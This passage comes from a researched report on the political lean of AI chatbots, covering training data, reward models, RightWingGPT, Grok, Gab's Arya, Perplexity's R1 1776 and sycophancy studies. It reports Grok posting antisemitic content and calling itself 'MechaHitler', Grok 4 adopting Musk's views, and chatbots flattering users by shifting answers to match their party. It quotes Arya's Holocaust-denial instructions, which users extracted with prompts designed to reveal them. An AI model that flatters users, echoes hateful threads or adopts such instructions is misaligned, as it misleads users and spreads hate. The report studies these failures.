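| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The researchers searched the collections of facts for political content and removed what they found before training, so left-wing material in the collections cannot explain the result. Political content made up about 2% of the misconception questions and less than 1% of the other collections.

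The lean could also come from style. If false statements and right-wing statements both used words like "not" more often, a reward model could learn to score statements containing them lower, whatever the statements meant. Fulay and colleagues checked this with a program that looked only at single words and short sequences of words. It reproduced the lean for the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, but not for the other three collections. Such a program can miss subtler features, such as tone. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which was not about politics, found that reward models often exaggerate superficial patterns in raters' choices, so style remains a plausible influence on models trained on human preferences.

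A third explanation is that one side's positions fit the facts better. Where a party's usual position conflicts with the evidence, a model that has learned to recognise truth should score that position lower. This fits the general direction of the result, but not the pattern across topics. The scientific evidence is far clearer on the human causes of climate change than on the merits of labour unions, yet the truth-trained models leaned more than three times as far left on unions as on climate change. They favoured the right on the death penalty, although facts alone cannot settle whether the state should execute people. Many of the statements are about what governments should do, so fact-checking would do little to settle them.

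The lean may instead come from the underlying language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The reward models scored possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". When the researchers trained their own reward models on identical human choices, the difference shrank but was still present after 77,000 comparisons. The Llama and Gemma versions came close together after roughly 100,000, but versions built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both.

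This study did not measure left and right, but it shows that a reward model's values are not simply those of its raters. The truth-trained models could likewise have inherited their lean from Pythia, the model they all started from. Pythia learned from the Pile, where Ceron and colleagues found 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Inheritance would explain why four unrelated collections of facts led to a similar lean, and why that lean appeared without any raters. It does not easily explain the exception on taxes, since documents in the Pile that opposed free-market policies outnumbered those in favour by 1,680 to 611. Fulay and colleagues left the cause open, and no later experiment described here has settled it, but inheritance is the best-supported explanation because Christian and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism directly.

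### What is known about the raters

Very little is publicly known about the people who rate commercial chatbots' answers. OpenAI once described a young, college-educated group of raters, but there is no record of how they voted. Rozado (2023), in *Danger in the Machine*, lists both the raters' own judgements and their instructions as possible sources of ChatGPT's lean, but the two are hard for outsiders to separate. For example, a rater who prefers an answer without an opinion may be following the developer's instructions.

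Giving raters the same poll questions as the public would allow a direct comparison. Without such data, researchers have tried to infer raters' views from reward models. Elle put 493 of Pew's questions to seven open reward models, converted the scores for the answer options into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. Southerners with less formal education matched the models most closely. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high for similarity, and people with strong political views ranked low. The order of the groups was fairly similar across the seven models.

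This is surprising if the reward models had absorbed the opinions of young, liberal graduates. However, Fulay's study found that reward models from OpenAssistant and UltraRM favoured left-wing statements, and Elle's study also used reward models from those two projects. The results may conflict because the tests differed. Elle's rankings could suffer from a problem that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in language models, where answers spread almost evenly across the options look most like those of whichever group is most divided. Fulay's study avoids this problem by directly comparing two opposed statements, so it is better evidence of a left lean, though it still cannot show that the raters caused that lean.

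Elle also tried describing a group to the reward models, or telling them to answer as a member of that group. This barely changed the scores and often made the match with the group worse. To make feedback training represent the public, a developer would probably have to recruit different raters or weight their choices, instead of adding an instruction to the reward model.

### RightWingGPT

A small amount of further training can reverse a political lean like ChatGPT's, whatever its origin. Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, gave ChatGPT 15 political questionnaires in January 2023, and 14 of them classified its answers as left-leaning. To build a right-leaning chatbot, he then trained a related OpenAI model on 354 right-leaning answers to political test questions and 224 longer answers, some inspired by conservative thinkers such as Thomas Sowell and Milton Friedman. He enlarged the set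 by using another model to rephrase the questions. The computing cost less than $300.

The resulting model, which he called RightWingGPT, consistently gave right-of-centre answers to questionnaires that he had not used in training. It also took right-wing positions in longer conversations, so the training had changed more than its questionnaire answers.

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo and far more text. Rozado trained a new RightWingGPT on 31,848 passages, including articles from *National Review*, excerpts from conservative books and answers written by GPT-3.5 itself. LeftWingGPT was trained on a similar amount of left-wing material, and DepolarizingGPT on text that tries to combine the two sides. On the questionnaires, the first two models' scores moved in the intended directions, and DepolarizingGPT's ended up nearer the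 centre. *How Chatbots became Political* puts the total training cost at about $2,000. The right-wing material came to 6.8 million tokens, compared with the trillions used to train a modern base model.

Feng and colleagues got mostly small shifts from training models on partisan news and forum posts. Rozado's examples included answers to political questions, which are what the questionnaires measure. The form of the material therefore seems to matter as well as its politics, but the comparison is only suggestive because the models also differed.

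Training a model on choices between answers can also give it a political slant. Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned* (2024) describes how a team there trained versions of Llama and Mistral to favour either the left-leaning or the right-leaning answer to each question. According to the team's paper, *PoliTune* (2024), another model wrote the opposing answers while posing as a supporter of the other party. A Mistral model trained to favour the right-leaning answers then scored on the right of the Political Compass. Real raters mostly compare answers unrelated to politics, so their influence is probably weaker and less consistent.

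Rozado suggests that ChatGPT's left-wing lean could be an accidental result of raters' instructions or prevailing cultural norms, and none of this evidence shows that OpenAI created it deliberately. He also suggests that the lean could have spread from ChatGPT to other companies' models, which are often trained on its answers. That might help explain why Olmo 3's example conversations, some of which other models wrote, are more lopsided than its web text.

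### Whose views the data over-represent

Large news publishers are one group whose views carry extra weight. Ceron and colleagues matched the web addresses in their samples to 94 of the most-visited American news sites. In Dolma 3, about 85% of the matched documents came from sites that published more left-leaning than right-leaning articles. But 74 of the 94 sites fit that description, so the imbalance largely reflects which news sites are popular and need not come from the developer's selection. Rozado gives a similar explanation for ChatGPT, pointing to the influence of news organisations and universities, whose staff mostly lean left.

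The imbalance is much greater on some issues than on others. In RefinedWeb, documents supporting civil rights, minority protections and gender equality outnumbered opposing ones by 2,044 to 641. On immigration the split was close, with 234 documents in favour of tighter limits and 280 against. That happens to resemble the even split in Gallup's 2026 poll, but not the majority who wanted less immigration two years earlier. A fixed collection of text cannot reflect such a shift, so an unchanged model could match the public one year and misrepresent it the next.

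These figures also count documents rather than people, so prolific writers influence them more. Later training then relies on comparatively few examples and choices, and gives each one much more weight. The second premise is wrong as a general claim because no stage of this process samples the opinions of a chatbot's users.

The evidence also suggests that if removing the later training exposed the politics of the underlying text, the model would probably still lean left on most issues, though more mildly, rather than express the views of a conservative majority. A chatbot that consistently gives right-wing answers has probably had something added to it, and RightWingGPT shows that this takes little effort.

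## Grok and other chatbots sold as unfiltered

Both companies and researchers have made chatbots that give right-leaning answers, but the companies usually sell theirs as unfiltered. The best known is Grok, which xAI launched in 2023 and connected to X, Musk's social network. Musk has advertised it as the most "based" chatbot, which Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* explains as the least compromised by liberal dogma. In March 2026, an xAI spokesperson called Grok 4.20 "the only non-woke AI in existence" and promised "unfiltered, evidence-based answers", according to Miller's *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (2026).

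At the time, Musk and other X users were sharing screenshots that compared Grok's answers with those of its rivals. Asked whether America is on stolen land, Grok answered no, ChatGPT and Claude answered yes, and Gemini called the answer complex. Asked whether Trump was right to authorise an attack on Iran, Grok answered yes, ChatGPT answered no, and the other two called the question too nuanced for a yes or no. Grok's supporters picked these examples, so they are weak evidence of how it usually behaves. They do show that Grok sometimes took sides, but a model may do so because its developer instructed it to. xAI also presented the answers as true, not as the majority's opinion.

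### Hartford's case for uncensored models

Eric Hartford is a developer who modifies openly available models and republishes them. In *Uncensored Models* (2023), he argues that many open models are trained on ChatGPT's answers and so pick up its refusals and what he calls a "liberal and progressive political bias". He gives four reasons why people should also have models without the refusals or the bias.

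His first reason is that no single set of values is correct for everyone. "Every demographic and interest group deserves their model", he writes, naming Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims among them. His second is that restrictions get in the way of legitimate work. A novelist may need characters who do terrible things, and being curious about something dangerous is not the same as doing it. Third, he owns his computer, so he thinks a model running on it should do what he wants, as his toaster does. Finally, he argues that anyone who wants to build a model around their own values needs to start from one that doesn't already contain somebody else's.

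Hartford's argument doesn't depend on what the average user thinks, because if every group deserves its own model, there is little reason to build one around the average. He also accepts that a popular public chatbot should resist dangerous and controversial questions, so his essay gives only limited support to a product like Grok, which replies to strangers in public.

The weak point of Hartford's approach is his plan to remove "biased answers" as well as refusals. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, but a reader commenting on the essay asked how anyone would identify a biased answer without applying their own bias. Hartford's models still learn from example conversations that somebody chooses to keep.

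### Political instructions in Grok's early prompts

Grok's answers disappointed many people who wanted a conservative alternative. When Grok 3 came out in February 2025, X users complained that it seemed to become more "woke" as it became more capable, as Dave Lee notes in *Elon Musk's chatbot can be non-woke or truthful, not both*. He quotes an xAI worker who described the company's general idea as training "the MAGA version of ChatGPT".

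Changing the system prompt was a faster way to change Grok's answers, and people at xAI did this for political purposes more than once. In February, users found an instruction in the prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and said the company had reversed the change. In May, Grok began to mention the unfounded claim of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. Czopek reports that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt and promised to publish its prompts from then on. Publishing them made it easier for outsiders to match later changes in Grok's answers to changes in its instructions.

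### The events of June and July 2025

The next dispute started with Grok's sources. In June, Grok told an X user that right-wing political violence in America "tends to be more deadly" than left-wing violence. Several studies support that claim, according to The Decoder's article *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. When another user complained, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. He had also objected to its use of *Rolling Stone* and Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media.

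On June 21 Musk asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", which he planned to use to train Grok. The replies that Czopek examined included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Covid vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. The replies came from people who saw Musk's post and wanted to influence Grok, so they were a badly skewed sample even of X users.

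Musk announced on July 4 that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over the following days, xAI changed the published prompt, instructing Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were substantiated. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a non-profit that informs the public about AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) that this was more aggressive than earlier wording, which had only warned Grok against automatically deferring to mainstream sources. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, also reports that Grok told one user that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation.

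Grok gave much worse answers on July 8. A troll using the name Cindy Steinberg on X had described children killed in floods at a Christian camp in Texas as "future fascists". Grok responded that people with surnames like Steinberg kept appearing in extreme left-wing activism, and added a phrase from an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which twentieth-century historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Adolf Hitler. It also recommended putting people in camps and called itself "MechaHitler".

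xAI stopped Grok's replies that evening. The next day Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. He also released Grok 4 that day, as he had planned before the incident.

### xAI's explanation

A fuller explanation came late on July 11, when the company apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI traced the posts to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, which had accidentally brought back old instructions for replying on X. The update was live for 16 hours, or until about 3 p.m. the next day. To find the cause, the company said, it ran experiments that included ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour changes. It blamed three lines:

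- Grok should "tell it like it is" and not be "afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and "Reflect that in your response".
- It should reply "just like a human, keep it engaging", without repeating what the post already contained.

xAI did not pair each line with exactly one effect. It said that the effort to be engaging led Grok to set aside its "core values" and express "unethical or controversial opinions". It blamed the instruction about tone for making Grok stay consistent with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused or answered responsibly. The line about bluntness got no separate explanation. Together, according to the company, the three lines made Grok reinforce whatever leaning users had already brought out in it, which is a form of sycophancy.

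The explanation is plausible, because an instruction to reflect the tone of a thread pushes an assistant back towards continuing whatever text it is given, as a base model does. If the thread is full of abuse, the reply may be abusive too.

xAI's explanation does not fit some of the posts well. Engadget reports that Grok sometimes produced Nazi references without any prompting, which is hard to reconcile with Musk's description of a bot that was too eager to please. Even the Steinberg exchange fits only partly. The troll's reported words were about dead children, not Jews, so the remark about surnames must have come from other posts in the thread or from Grok itself. Grok read earlier posts as well as the one it was answering, so a reply that looked unprompted could still have been an echo, but xAI's explanation holds only if there was something hateful to echo each time.

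Critics also suspected the prompt, which xAI had deliberately changed a few days earlier. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change a chatbot's responses. "You turn the dial for politically incorrect", he said, and a flood of politically incorrect posts follows. He added that Grok was trained partly on X posts, which can be full of conspiracy theories.

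xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims after the incident but restored it on July 15, which suggests that the company did not consider it the main cause. Without the results of xAI's experiments, outsiders can't tell how much each instruction contributed. Both explanations, though, involve instructions that xAI had added.

### Whether the posts showed Grok without its filter

Some people on the far right saw the incident differently. Andrew Torba, chief executive of the social network Gab, called it a "brief glimpse of an uncensored Grok". This view applies the first premise of the average-user argument to a real case, holding that the filter failed and what the model had learned came out.

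In a *New York Times* analysis summarised by The Decoder, reporters gave Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. They recreated earlier versions of Grok by supplying the prompts xAI had used at different times, and also tested a version for businesses that runs without those editorial instructions. The business version gave much more neutral answers than the public one, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini, although it should have been the most extreme if Torba were right.

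The public version's answers changed along with its instructions, sometimes within days. The first two rows below come from The Decoder's summary of the analysis, and the third from WBUR (2025), an American public radio station.

| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has the left or the right been more violent since 2016? | Could not say without "neutral statistics" (May 16) | The left, by number of incidents (July 6) |
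| How many genders are there? | "Potentially infinite" (July 8) | Two (July 11) |
| What is the greatest threat to Western civilisation? | Misinformation and disinformation | Low fertility rates, after Musk promised to fix the answer |

The later answer on violence was based on the number of incidents, while the statement that started the dispute in June was about deaths. Grok's answer could therefore switch sides because the measure changed, without any new evidence about incidents or deaths.

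By July 11, the prompts had shifted Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, but to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the newspaper's view that the mixed shifts showed the limits of Musk's control.

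The business version is not a pure test of the first premise either, because xAI's later training had already shaped it. Torba is right that Grok could not have written those posts without having learned antisemitic material somewhere, but the instructions and the thread determined which of the many voices in its training data it imitated.

A thread on X is also a poor guide to what Grok's users think, because it contains posts only from people who chose to join in, and some of them did so to provoke the bot. The Antisemitism Research Center describes a user who got Grok to debate Gab's chatbot. The two ended up arguing over whether Jews murder Christian children, so part of what Grok was responding to was written by another chatbot rather than a person.

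### Grok's search for a view of its own

According to an xAI statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), when users asked Grok 4 what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had made it, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as the answer.

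xAI added an instruction to base answers on independent analysis. It also wrote in the prompt that following its developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", and that it was working on a fix to the model itself, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). Nobody had to tell Grok to agree with Musk. With no view of its own to report, it went looking for one, and the owner's was easy to find.

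Search still seems to shape Grok's politics. In October 2026, Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races in the US midterm elections. Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), it recommended the Republican even in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts, where most voters would presumably disagree.

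When the researchers turned off web search for 30 races, leaving Grok with only what it had learned in training, it refused to choose in 27 of them and picked the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that Grok's search terms and sources largely determined its choices. The sample is small, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Grok's Republican recommendations reflect what it learned from ordinary people's writing.

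The researchers also noticed that a request to Grok contained about 1,240 tokens that they had not written and could neither see nor remove. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) suggests that these may be hidden instructions. If so, xAI's published prompts are incomplete, and users who rely on them can't know all the instructions that influence Grok's answers.

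### Gab's Arya

Gab's chatbot, Arya, is more openly partisan. Gab is a far-right network whose founder, Torba, describes himself as a Christian nationalist. In early 2024 it launched nearly 100 chatbot characters, including versions of Hitler and Trump, with Arya as the default. Gilbert reports in *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust* that Arya listed its instructions when given prompts designed to reveal them. They included "You believe the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated" and "You are against vaccines". Downes quotes a longer extract from the article, in which Arya is also instructed to believe that climate change is a scam.

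Chatbots sometimes invent text when asked for their prompts, so this list is less reliable than a published one. But Torba's marketing is consistent with it. In an email after Grok's July posts, he told Gab users that Arya was the only model to score consistently in the right-wing part of the Political Compass. He also said Arya operated on the same principle as the uncensored Grok, and that this was a "foundational feature" and not a temporary bug. FCAS, an American foundation that campaigns against antisemitism, reproduces the email in *Gab AI* (2025).

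These two claims are hard to reconcile, because removing restrictions alone would probably leave a model that still leaned left. A consistent right-wing score is more likely to come from instructions about which views to express. FCAS gives more weight to the lack of safeguards and to training on Gab posts, but acknowledges that Gab has published nothing about how it trained or moderated the model.

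Other evidence suggests that Arya's slant is a design choice. *Right-Wing Chatbots Turbocharge America's Political and Cultural Wars* (Myers and Thompson, 2025) describes Arya and a similar product, Enoch, as chatbots made for right-wing customers, with answers that promote Christian nationalism. The chatbots labelled protests as political violence while playing down the actions of violent right-wing groups.

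Hartford's first argument, that Republicans deserve their own model, is the best defence of such a product. It would justify building a chatbot openly for one side, but not claiming that the chatbot has no filter. The argument also holds only if the chatbot's instructions match what that side thinks, and there is no sign that Gab surveyed conservatives before writing Arya's instructions on the Holocaust.

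Arya's popularity doesn't show that its answers reflect what the average user thinks. After Gab opened it to questions on X on July 12, 2025, users tagged it in more than 92,000 posts within a few weeks, and it answered about 56,000 of them. FCAS found that roughly one in four of its posts concerned Jews, antisemitism or Israel, so its users weren't asking the questions a typical American would. Some may also have tagged it to mock it or to start a fight. Torba has written that most people believe whatever an AI model tells them, which would be a reason to care about how a chatbot changes opinions rather than how well it reflects them.

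### Perplexity's R1 1776

A stronger argument against censorship comes from DeepSeek's R1 model, where the censor is easy to identify. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, openly released R1 in January 2025. On subjects that the Chinese Communist Party restricts, the model often refused to answer or repeated the government's position. Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, wanted to use R1's reasoning ability but said it could not do so "without first mitigating its bias and censorship", eWeek reports. Perplexity retrained the model and published the new version as R1 1776, a name meant to symbolise freedom of information.

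Human experts identified about 300 topics that the party was known to censor, and Perplexity then trained the model further to answer questions about them. Sherwood News' *Perplexity claims to have purged Chinese censorship and propaganda* quotes examples from Aravind Srinivas, the company's chief executive, including what China's form of government is, who Xi Jinping is, and how Taiwanese independence might affect the chipmaker Nvidia's share price.

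Perplexity tested the new model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and other language models judged how likely it was to avoid a question or give an overly sanitised answer. The company reports in *R1 1776* that the model remained "uncensored" on these subjects and did about as well as the original on mathematics and reasoning.

Perplexity's argument avoids several problems in the case for Grok. Perplexity names the restricted subjects in advance, whereas critics can call almost any answer they dislike "woke". Many of the questions also have factual answers, so readers can check whether the new model is more accurate. The argument doesn't depend on popular opinion either, since what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 would be the same even if most of the model's users had never heard of it.

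Even here, Perplexity added training rather than simply removing a filter. The new answers could come from what DeepSeek's model had already learned, from Perplexity's examples, or from both. Alibaba's Qwen became pro-Chinese only in later training, which gives some indirect support to the first explanation, but Perplexity's description is not enough to tell the two sources apart.

In the discussion *Sad to see global research being torn apart because of political stance* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, one user objected that neither DeepSeek nor Perplexity had overcome its biases, and that the name "1776" was a political symbol. The name is weak evidence about the model's answers, but the objection applies to Perplexity's claim that they are "unbiased". Perplexity's test measured whether the model avoided questions or sanitised its answers, not whether it treated the sides of a dispute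 fairly, so a model that gave the American government's view on every question about Taiwan could pass.

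## The experiment in which chatbots changed sides with the asker's party

xAI blamed Grok's posts of July 2025 on instructions that made it reinforce whatever leaning users had already brought out. Other chatbots do something similar without any such instruction. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answers to what it infers the user believes or wants to hear. It complicates most measurements of political slant, because researchers usually send a model their questions without saying who is asking.

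Researchers usually measure sycophancy by repeating a question and changing only the information the model has about the asker. For *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), Törnberg and Schimmel did this in April 2026 with six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They used the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from a Pew quiz that sorts people into political types, and 1,540 questions from Pew's polls.

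In the first round, the models answered everything without any information about the asker. In the second, the researchers repeated the Compass, the quiz and the 500 poll questions that most divide the two parties, but varied how the asker was described. One version began, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and another said the asker was a progressive Democrat. The questions and answer options stayed the same. The two rounds produced 30,990 responses.

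For each poll question, the researchers used the Wasserstein distance to check whether the model's answer was closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. When the asker wasn't identified, the six models were closer to Democrats on 70–77% of the 500 questions. This rose to 85–93% when the asker was a progressive Democrat. It fell to 14–43% when the asker was a conservative Republican, so every model was closer to Republicans on most questions. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed the most. On the Political Compass, GPT-4o stayed left of centre, while the other five models crossed from left of centre to right of centre.

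### Why the models moved further right than left

Törnberg and Schimmel calculate that the shift towards the Republican asker was eight times as large as the shift towards the Democratic one. Because the leftward shift was close to zero, small changes in it would change that ratio a lot. When they ran the main questions three more times and averaged the results, the answers no longer moved closer to those of real Democrats when the asker was a Democrat.

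Much of the difference is probably a ceiling effect. A model that is closer to Democrats on about 74% of questions can rise by only 26 points but can fall by 74. At the midpoint of each range, the shift was about 58% of the maximum possible for the Democratic asker and about 61% for the Republican asker, so the two shifts are fairly similar by this measure.

Other experiments support this explanation. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) instructed seven models to adopt political personas. It concluded that models can seem to follow instructions better in one direction simply because they start off-centre. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) scored free-text answers on a scale from -10 (left) to +10 (right), which leaves more room for answers to move in either direction.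 The two models that reacted most to a user's political identity moved by up to 9 points to the right and 7 to the left.

Törnberg and Schimmel also found that the models furthest to the left at the start moved furthest to the right for the Republican asker (a correlation of 0.80). They take this as a sign that the models were accommodating the asker, since a model with a firm ideology should have moved less. But models that started further left would also have moved further if all six ended up in roughly the same place. That could happen if the models were following an instruction, so the correlation can't show whether they were doing that or accommodating the asker. It is also based on only six models.

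### Do models assume that a Democrat is asking?

The researchers' more ambitious claim is that models lean left in standard tests partly because they treat an unidentified asker as someone who wants a left-leaning answer. To check this, they had each model name the answer the asker wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan poll questions before giving its own. With no asker identified, the models named the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time and the Republicans' 11% of the time. They named the Democratic answer 87% of the time for the progressive Democrat and 19% of the time for the conservative Republican.

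In another test, the models described the person most likely to be asking. About 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, a pollster or someone similar, usually because of the multiple-choice format. Törnberg and Schimmel note that public debate often portrays academics as left-leaning and suggest that the models were accommodating this imagined researcher.

However, the models also rated the imagined asker's politics, and the average was 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), close to the midpoint. They apparently predicted that a politically neutral person would want the Democratic answer. One explanation is that a model predicts that a reasonable asker wants the answer it would give anyway. In that case, the model's lean would cause its guess about what the asker wants, rather than result from it.

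The researchers also introduced the asker as a university researcher auditing AI models. This changed each model's share of Democratic-leaning answers by no more than 5 points. Their theory predicts such a small change, because it holds that models already answer as if a researcher were asking. But the result would be the same if models adapted only to askers who reveal their politics.

A small follow-up with non-partisan askers is a better test. The table shows how far the models' answers to the 30 questions were from Democrats' answers, averaged over the six models. Zero means a perfect match, and 1 means the greatest possible distance.

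| Who is asking | Distance from Democrats' answers |
|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 0.19 |
| Student doing civics homework | 0.25 |
| Nobody identified | 0.26 |
| Retiree with a survey from the mail | 0.29 |
| Ordinary American answering a survey | 0.29 |
| Conservative Republican | 0.72 |

On these questions, telling a chatbot that an ordinary American is asking does little to change its lean. The answers moved only about 7% as far as they did for the conservative Republican, though GPT-5 was a partial exception, with its distance rising from 0.17 to 0.32. If the lean came mainly from deference to an imagined academic, the ordinary American should have received clearly different answers.

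Törnberg and Schimmel write that the left lean in the standard tests is real, and they don't claim that a neutral prompt would remove it. Their experiment is strong evidence that a model's answers change when the prompt indicates the asker's party, but much weaker evidence about why the model leans left without that information.

### Sycophancy or role-play

A model might read "as a conservative Republican" as a request to answer like one, in which case the experiment would show instruction-following rather than sycophancy. In *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024) found that models may not clearly distinguish a user's self-description from an instruction to play a role. They gave six commercial models 418 policy statements from German voting-advice questionnaires, introducing either the user ("I am") or the model ("You are") as a named politician. The two wordings had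 similar effects. When the user was introduced as Friedrich Merz, for example, agreement with his Christian Democrats rose by 8.7 percentage points. In the published version, Batzner and colleagues (2025) call such shifts persona steering and reject the label "sycophancy".

Törnberg and Schimmel accept that instruction-following probably plays some part. Their best evidence that it isn't the whole explanation comes from another version of the experiment, in which the asker was a researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation studying policy attitudes. This asker didn't request a conservative answer, but the models still moved to the right, though less than for the self-described Republican.

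Fu and colleagues tested this more directly by asking 13 models for a short opinion on invented news items about policy disputes. In some versions, the system prompt described the user as belonging to one of nine political groups defined by Pew, such as "Committed Conservatives". It didn't assign the model a role or give the user's opinion on the issue. All 13 models still moved towards the position they associated with the user's group. Role-play can't easily explain this result, but the test had two limitations: the prompt said that the analysis was for this user, which could have encouraged some tailoring, and other language models scored the answers.

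The same study found that reacting to a user's identity and reacting to a user's opinion are different weaknesses. Llama 3.3 70B's answers moved little in response to identity but a lot toward a stated opinion. Answers from Kimi K2.5, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, moved a lot in response to identity and slightly away from stated opinions. When a user labelled a committed conservative expressed a left-leaning view, Kimi's answer moved 6.9 points to the right, toward the stereotype of the user's group and away from the view the user had expressed.

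### How feedback training can reward agreement

Feedback training is a likely cause of sycophancy, because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60 of 100 raters lean left and 40 lean right, and each picks the answer closer to their own politics 70% of the time. If the prompts don't reveal the raters' politics, the left-leaning answer wins 54% of the comparisons (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). If they do, the answer that matches the rater's politics wins 70% of the time, whichever side the rater is on.

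A reward model can learn from both patterns. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, the usual formula implies that the 54% preference would lead it to give the left-leaning answer about 83 times in 100 when the asker's politics aren't stated. When they are stated, the 70% preference would lead it to give the matching answer more than 99 times in 100. Training on the same raters' preferences would therefore produce a chatbot that leans left by default but gives right-leaning answers to Republicans. This is close to what Törnberg and Schimmel observed, and it doesn't require the model to treat the asker as a left-wing academic.

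Text prediction may also contribute. In ordinary writing, conservative opinions usually follow the words "as a conservative Republican", so a model trained only to predict text would tend to produce such opinions after that phrase. But *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which training models to be assistants made them more sycophantic in long conversations.

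### Simulated partisans in longer conversations

Most people don't announce their party before asking a question. *AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users who revealed their politics through argument instead. A DeepSeek model played five characters, ranging from a left-wing activist to a right-wing populist, each in three tones. The characters discussed immigration, elections and vaccines with ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) and Grok, and never stated their ideology. A character ended the conversation with one code word if it judged the chatbot convinced, and with another if it gave up.

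According to the abstract of *AI Pandering*, the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. This figure probably overstates the problem, because a chatbot could sometimes agree with both characters without contradicting itself. For example, the populist argued that individuals have a right to question official medical claims, while the mainstream liberal argued that medical professionals and regulators should determine vaccine safety.

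The chatbots also answered factual questions after the conversations. When asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT gave a clear "no" more than 85% of the time after talking to the centrist or liberal characters, but only 60–70% of the time after talking to the populist. The softer answers typically acknowledged "concerns" before stating that investigations had found no evidence. Grok showed a smaller difference in the same direction, despite its reputation for leaning right. ChatGPT always rejected the claim that vaccines do more harm than good, and Grok nearly always did. The chatbots seem to have adapted most where they could hedge without saying something plainly false.

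The chatbots also adapted their answers on subjects unrelated to politics. ChatGPT gave the left-wing activist 39% of its recommendations for health-food and vegan restaurants, compared with the 20% that equal treatment of the five characters would have produced. The activist had not mentioned food preferences, so the chatbot was responding to a stereotype, as in Fu's study.

Bisbee and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit, because the characters expressed their politics more clearly than most people do. They also looked for this behaviour in 7,674 political conversations between real users and older versions of ChatGPT. They scored the users' and ChatGPT's wording from -1 to +1, based on its use of liberal terms, such as "undocumented worker", or conservative ones, such as "illegal immigrant". When a user's score was one point higher, ChatGPT's was about 0.32 points higher.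 Repeating someone's vocabulary is much weaker than agreeing with them, but it shows that chatbots adapt to real users as well as simulated ones.

Nogueira and colleagues compared two ways a user might bring up politics. In five-turn conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, a simulated user either pressed a model for its opinion or argued for one side without asking for an opinion. The researchers tested 13 models on 38 topics, including abortion, gun access and the shape of the Earth. They classed a model as sycophantic on a topic if it ended up agreeing with both the user who supported a claim and the user who opposed it. The table gives the share of topics on which this happened for seven of the models.

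| Model | Direct questions | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2 | 32% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 37% |
| Grok 4.2 | 45% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 87% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34% | 95% |
| Median of all 13 models | 50% | 79% |

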